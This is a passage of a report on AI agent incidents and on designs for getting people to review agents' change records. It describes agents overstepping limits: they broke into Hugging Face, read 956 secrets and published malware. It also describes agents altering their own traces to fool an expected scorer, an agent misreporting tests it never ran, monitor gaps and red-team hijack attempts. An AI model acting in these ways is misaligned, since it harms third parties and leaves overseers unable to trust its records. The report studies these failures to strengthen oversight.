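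By then, two groups of staff had come across the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response were not aware of the board or its significance. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July, and had a new message board that afternoon.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. As at Target, people opened the alerts but misjudged them or didn't pass on what they knew.

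According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors, programs that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests, and nobody was reading the agents' reasoning when one wrote during the break-in, "This is arguably unauthorized."

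### Two companies with parts of the same record

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that it did so "earlier this week" and that software using a language model had picked out the signals from the daily noise. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it.

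On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. Nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

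The monitoring tool raised the 19 July alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. While people investigated during those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials, and took control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face began examining its own evidence in the week of the attack. It used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 groups, from the agent's logs in a sandbox the agent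 had used.

### What three outside readers could cover

OpenAI also let outsiders read the traces. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

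Reading the messages alone would take over 190 hours at ten seconds each, while three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144 hours. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They also say their data did not include a small part of the relevant activity.

Even so, the traces changed the explanation of the attack. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility on 21 July, it said the models had been trying to get the test's solutions, and Hugging Face concluded the same from the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents could already work out the correct answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had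 got them. A log of actions would show the same break-in under either explanation.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the outside review to 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly all the traces they read were from 7 July or later. Their review did not include the May training runs or OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of who saw which warning comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they point out.

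### Anthropic's traces from April

Prompted by OpenAI's admission two days earlier, Anthropic began a review of its security tests on 23 July and stopped running new ones the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no access to the internet, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

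The incidents took place in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone opening runs at random would have had to read about 20,000, on average, to find the first. Anthropic found all six within two days because it knew to look for signs that a model had reached the internet from a place that should have been sealed off. Verizon's investigators had a similar advantage over the firms they worked for. The traces had been there for up to three months, and apparently nobody had looked for them.

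Someone who opened the right trace would have had little trouble understanding it. In the four runs that affected one organisation, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. In another incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that this was a simulation. It published the package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real computers. The registry's security software removed it after about an hour, without any access to Anthropic's traces.

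Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. It acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the traces or network logs more thoroughly.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a further case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the institute's transcripts when it wrote its August risk report, according to rud.is (2026), a personal site that analysed the report.

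### What the companies promised

The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The card industry has also tried to close this gap in weekend monitoring.

OpenAI made the most detailed commitments. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, use tools in training or testing. For its more powerful Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically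 if nobody answers, and on clearer rules about who can halt a run or approve restarting it.

The 30-minute rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June the on-call staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. Under the new rule they would have needed to show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, responders would have had to pause the tests by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule may not have covered either alert, because both came from security software and OpenAI describes the rule for alerts from its reasoning monitors. It also applies only to the most severe alerts.

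OpenAI says that its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had been using the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so they may still miss the next case. The claim also doesn't cover how many harmless runs the monitors would have flagged that day.

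Anthropic promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test traces, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside vendors more rigorously. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. It expects its monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance.

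The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, and said that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but it began the review only after OpenAI's disclosure. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, which would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

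### Is a record worth keeping if people read it only afterwards?

If an audit trail is like an insurance policy, as NIST suggests, an unread one can still help people reconstruct events and assign responsibility later, and it may deter misconduct.

Reconstruction worked well in these cases. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so without the traces they might never have learned that an agent had been inside their systems. In one case, the agent had taken login credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. The database's owner had no reason to replace the credentials until Anthropic called.

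This depends on keeping the traces for long enough. By 23 July, a company that deleted them after 90 days, a common limit for security logs, would have lost everything from before 24 April, perhaps including the earliest incidents. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum would have been enough, though the Act might not apply to these tests.

The records were less useful for assigning responsibility. They did establish that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI could say which actions came from GPT-5.6 Sol and which from the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Many of the agents shared a single Artifactory login until July, so an ordinary log that recorded only the account could not have distinguished them, much as Okafor's database log couldn't distinguish Okafor from the agent. But the traces of what the agents did don't explain why the staff on call let a test continue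 on 27 June, or why the team that had seen the message board in May didn't raise the alarm more widely. Answering those questions would require the staff's messages and decisions, which the outside investigators did not examine.

There is little sign that expecting their records to be read deterred the agents, and some evidence that it led to more misconduct. Wijk and colleagues found that agents expected the scorer to read their traces and disqualify them if they had obtained the answer improperly, so some looked for ways to alter their traces. About 7% of the traces the investigators evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small. The scorer did not check for improperly obtained answers, and OpenAI says that agents could have submitted the answers they already had and passed. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they assumed that somebody would read the record.

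These agents met the National Computer Security Center's condition for deterrence, since they believed that someone used the trail. But they expected to lose a test score, not a job, and most were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An employee who fears dismissal is in a very different position, so the incident doesn't refute the Center's claim about people. Some agents in the excerpts OpenAI published refused to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical", and none of the refusals mentioned being caught. The incident does mean that a developer shouldn't count on a record to make an agent behave better, and should store the record where the agent can't change it.

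The publicity had a clearer effect on the companies. Anthropic's own traces had gone unread for months, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to open them within two days.

The delay also did harm, which leaving an insurance policy unread would not. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. When OpenAI reviewed the training traces after the attack, it found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their tools and searched for hidden files during a run that contributed to the unreleased model. The training had rewarded this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in July. If OpenAI had read those traces in May or June, it could have corrected the training before the model took the test.

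## 2026: designs for getting agent change records reviewed

Users of many coding agents must answer an approval prompt before the agent runs a command or changes a file, whereas nobody at Anthropic had to open the traces that went unread from April. The prompt is a forced acknowledgment, and makers of agents can count how often users approve.

### Approving almost everything

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain the rise, and the two figures may not cover the same prompts.

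A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully will approve 98%. Users' settings are better evidence that many would rather not be asked. As of June 2026, 62% had used the mode that skips the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and argues that vendors shouldn't treat it as proof that the user wants the same answer next time.

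Many approval prompts also don't contain enough information for a good decision. Most in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, they had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to their files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script.

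### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic wanted to replace most of these prompts with auto mode, in which a language model acting as a classifier decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

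This was a seeded test entry, one per person. Anthropic published the totals and two of the four inner figures in the table, and the other two can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped just six more commands than auto mode alone, because the testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

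Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If testers who clicked through quickly also saw more prompts, they would account for some of the decline.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without stopping. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers protecting their own files might do better. The classifier had to recognise commands that were clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the tester's task, whereas real mistakes are more often a slightly excessive version of what the user wanted. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in these sessions, which matters because a classifier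 that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

According to the March post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the project's history on the server.

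Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What outsiders found

Anthropic paid two outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material the agents read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of such attacks, so the test provides little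 evidence about the classifier.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation. The test requests were deliberately written to be unclear about what the user had authorised. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined also involved unclear authorisation.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, identified a different weakness, which is that someone who sees only a command may not be able to tell what it will delete. Their example is `make clean && make`, which normally deletes a program's old build files and rebuilds it. What it deletes depends on instructions in a separate file. In one project the command removes only the build folder, and in another it removes the source code and its history.

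Their own tool, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records what happened, and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model rejects the effects, Caper restores the earlier state. In one case, a script that was supposed to check a project's software packages read a file of passwords and then tried to connect to the internet. The report on it was 3.4 kilobytes, while the raw trace was 165 kilobytes.

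| | Caper | Six existing systems, including auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on 682 tasks with a risk specific to each | 6.7% | 14.8% to 21.2% |
| Harm on 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool | 7.8% | 35.3% to 94.1% |

Caper wrongly blocked 1% of harmless versions of the second set. Like Anthropic, the researchers were testing their own product, and they built the second set themselves. They also ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier, so its results may differ from those of the version customers use. The comparison is still good evidence that automated approval based on the text of a command misses a lot of harm, even without human fatigue.

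### From approving an action to reading about it

These results describe how people respond to a prompt that stops their work, and a change record differs from such a prompt in several ways. A prompt appears without anyone opening it, so the testers' 13.6% measures understanding and attention, not whether people would open a record. People who want the agent to continue also have a reason to click through a prompt quickly. Reading a record later doesn't hold anything up, but people can skip it. A record can also show what an action did, which is unknown when the prompt appears.

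People do object to some of what agents show them. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so these figures don't measure how many errors people catch, but they suggest that people engage more with a plan or a result than with a line of code they are supposed to approve.

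Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't reliably review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions. These percentages are rough, because the developers were describing their own habits and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete or unreliable.

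Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons found in pull requests, were less likely to approve without careful checking four of the riskier types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. The survey can't show that reading diffs made them more careful, and they may already have been more cautious.

Auto mode also leaves more for people to check afterwards. It lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, partly because users can review those edits later. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. One engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. Auto mode became the default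 for most individual and small-team subscribers in August 2026, so for many of them reading the change record is now the main way to notice an unwanted edit.

### One action in 310

The simplest way to shorten a change record is to flag the actions that are hard to undo. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted these in 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Of 355,942 actions, 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as forced pushes, hard resets (which discard uncommitted work) and recursive deletes (which remove a folder and everything in it). That is one action in 310, or about one for every five sessions.

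Reading all 355,942 actions at ten seconds each would take almost 990 hours, while spending a minute on each flagged command would take 19 hours. A developer who runs 20 sessions a day would have about four commands to review instead of roughly 1,200 actions. The flagged commands probably come in clusters, though, since an agent tidying up a project may delete many folders in a row.

Nobody has counted how many of the 1,148 did harm. Most were probably routine, because developers often delete build folders. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 does harm the user would want to know about, and the pattern catches half of these. It would then flag 18 harmful actions across all the sessions. The table shows what our developer would see each day if the pattern were stricter or looser but still caught the same 18.

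| Harmless actions flagged | Flags in 20 sessions | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.32%, as in the real data | 4 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 12 | 0.5% |
| 8.5%, as in the first stage of auto mode's classifier | 103 | 0.06% |

Even at the rate in the real data, the developer would find a harmful command about once every 16 working days, after dismissing more than 60 harmless ones. If harm were ten times as common, about one flag in six would be harmful, making the list much more worth reading. At the first stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5%, reviewing flags for a minute each would take the developer an hour and three-quarters a day. Anthropic uses that stage only as a quick filter, and a second, more careful stage lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4%.

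A better rule could ignore deletions of files that the log shows the agent created earlier in the same session. That should remove many false alarms and miss few deletions that matter.

The pattern's misses are harder to fix. It checks the text of a command, so `make clean` would pass no matter what it deleted. It also misses unrequested changes that are easy to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The change to the invoice address at M. Okafor's firm is of the first kind, an ordinary update to one field that no list of dangerous commands would include.

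Commands that can't be undone should be checked before they run. In the record itself, the most useful flags mark changes that someone can still reverse, but not for much longer, such as a new invoice address before the next billing run.

### Seven designs

The table covers seven ways of getting people to review agents' changes. Most have been used outside AI, but few researchers have tested them on agents' records.

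| Design | How it works | Likely failure | Tested on agents' records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging irreversible changes | A rule picks out commands that are hard to undo | Many harmless flags; misses unrequested but reversible changes | Counted in real sessions, not tried with readers |
| Linking claims to evidence | Each statement in the report leads to the log entry behind it | Says nothing about changes the report omits | Yes, in a small study of finished answers |
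| Acknowledgment for a few entries | A person must confirm selected changes | People click through | Only as approval before an action |
| Seeded test entries | The firm plants fake bad changes and counts how many people catch | People learn to spot only the planted kind | Only in approval prompts |
| Random sampling | A person checks entries picked by chance | Rarely finds rare problems | Only to check an AI judge |
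| Review during execution | The agent pauses after each step for inspection | Needs someone to be present | Yes, with 16 spreadsheet users |
| Named owner | One person has the job of reading the record | The owner signs without reading | No |

### Following a claim to its source

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a claim about an action, such as "I edited the address", can link to the edit, while a claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", should link to the action that checked it. The software could mark an outcome claim if no such action exists. This would have exposed the agent that reported passing tests it never ran. It would also catch exact numbers that the logs don't support, such as "modified 39 files" in sessions with only a handful of logged edits.

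The link has to lead to the log. Claude Code can keep an agent working until a language model decides that the agent has reached a goal the user set. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), that model can't run commands or open files and judges only what the agent has put in the conversation. The agent can therefore satisfy a vague goal such as "finish the project" just by saying that it has finished.

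The best evidence on links is a test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a redesigned trace display helped people find errors sooner but did not help them find more. Someone also has to match claims to entries, and the AI judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried accepted the agent's claims too readily.

A bigger problem is that links start from the report. Okafor's agent reported only the change to the postal address, so its one claim would link to a genuine edit, and Okafor would have even more reason to be satisfied. To catch the other edit, the software would have to list the changes that no claim mentions. A list of everything the agent hadn't planned would be too long. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 87% of the steps in a typical log had no counterpart in the plan, mostly because plans are short. A list limited to changes, leaving out searches and file reads, would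 be much shorter, but nobody seems to have tested one on readers.

### Confirming only what matters

Developers say they would accept some interruptions. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when the instructions were ambiguous. Some users of auto mode already make such exceptions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches it off when an agent works on live systems and verifies each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health set it not to approve messages to other people. These customers appear in Anthropic's publicity, so they aren't typical, but their exceptions are sensible because a sent message or a broken live system is hard to put right. Anthropic still recommends personal review for risky changes to production systems.

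Fewer prompts alone probably won't make people attentive. Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to tire. What the prompt shows may matter more. For Okafor's agent, the prompt could show the old and new invoice addresses side by side and note that the request didn't mention them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action can be undone. A firm that holds back an agent's changes until someone confirms them should expect the hold to cause delays and become less effective over time, as the hospital block on drug orders did.

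### Testing the reader and testing the rule

A firm can estimate how much its reviewers miss by seeding its change records with known problems, and how much its flagging rules miss by reviewing a random sample. Most firms would need both, because reviewers may dismiss correct flags and don't see the changes that the rules fail to flag.

Anthropic's experiment is evidence that seeding can measure attention with little effort. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so testers could do no damage. A fake entry in a real change record needs more care, because a diligent reviewer might "restore" an invoice address that never changed and overwrite the correct one. The software would have to reveal the test as soon as the reviewer responded. The fakes would also need to vary, because seeding mostly teaches people to spot entries that resemble the fakes.

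Planting one entry per person is enough to estimate the catch rate of a thousand testers as a group, but not that of a single employee. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted entries could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. At one planted entry a week, the firm would need almost five months to get those 20 results.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare harmful changes. If 1 change in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding one. Sampling is much better for setting an upper limit on how common harmful changes are. A reviewer who carefully checks 300 random changes and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. Sampling also finds frequent mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 change out of 20, a sample of 100 would turn up about five mistakes.

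Sampling can also test an AI that checks agents' reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found their AI judge's weakness with only 99 hand-checked claims, and a company could use the same method in an afternoon or two.

### Reviewing while the agent works

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, a Microsoft Excel agent designed to involve people before there is a finished record to read. Pista stops whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop it shows the formula, the cells it reads and writes, and an explanation. The user can ask about the step, correct it, or try an alternative without losing the original.

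Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one set of spreadsheet tasks with Pista and another with a plain version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| | Pista | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People understood the agent's work better with Pista, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in problems noticed and requirements met were small, and the researchers report no statistical test of them. The count of problems noticed includes some that the tool itself flagged. Both versions left about half of the requirements unmet, so users who followed every step still accepted a lot of faulty work.

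The researchers conclude that people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and better review afterwards isn't enough. Their results support this for understanding but not for accuracy. One participant said that trusting Pista more meant not needing to check as thoroughly, which resembles the extra confidence people got from the redesigned trace display.

Each session lasted an hour, and each task took about 15 minutes. Over a whole day, pausing after every step would start to resemble the approval prompts that people click through. Pausing also removes much of the reason for using an agent, and nobody will be watching an agent that works from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

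### Whose job it is

Naming an owner means giving a particular person the job of reading an agent's record, with the authority to stop the agent or reverse a change. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from the contrast between the State Department and Target, and from the quality units that review drug batches before release. None of these cases involved agents, and an owner with too many records may sign them off without reading them.

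Published descriptions of agents seldom say who should read the records of their changes. Shi and DiFranzo did not count how many of the 63 public documents they studied name a reviewer, but they coded several functions that would need one.

| Function | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Passing a problem to a person or team | 7 | 43 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

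Many documents fall in the "partial" column because they mention human review or handing over a problem without explaining how it works. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a handover means little unless it is clear what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence they get and whether they can stop the agent. Only one person coded the documents, so another might have put some in different columns. The one clear example of a way to challenge an action came from a paper on the design of AI systems in general, not a description of a working agent.

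At Okafor's firm, the colleague who has to chase unpaid invoices would have more reason to check the address than the obvious owner, the person who gave the agent the task. Shi and DiFranzo also point out that people affected by an agent's change may have no access to its record and need to see only the part that concerns them. Here, an automatic notice to the customer's old e-mail address would reach the person most likely to know that the change was wrong.
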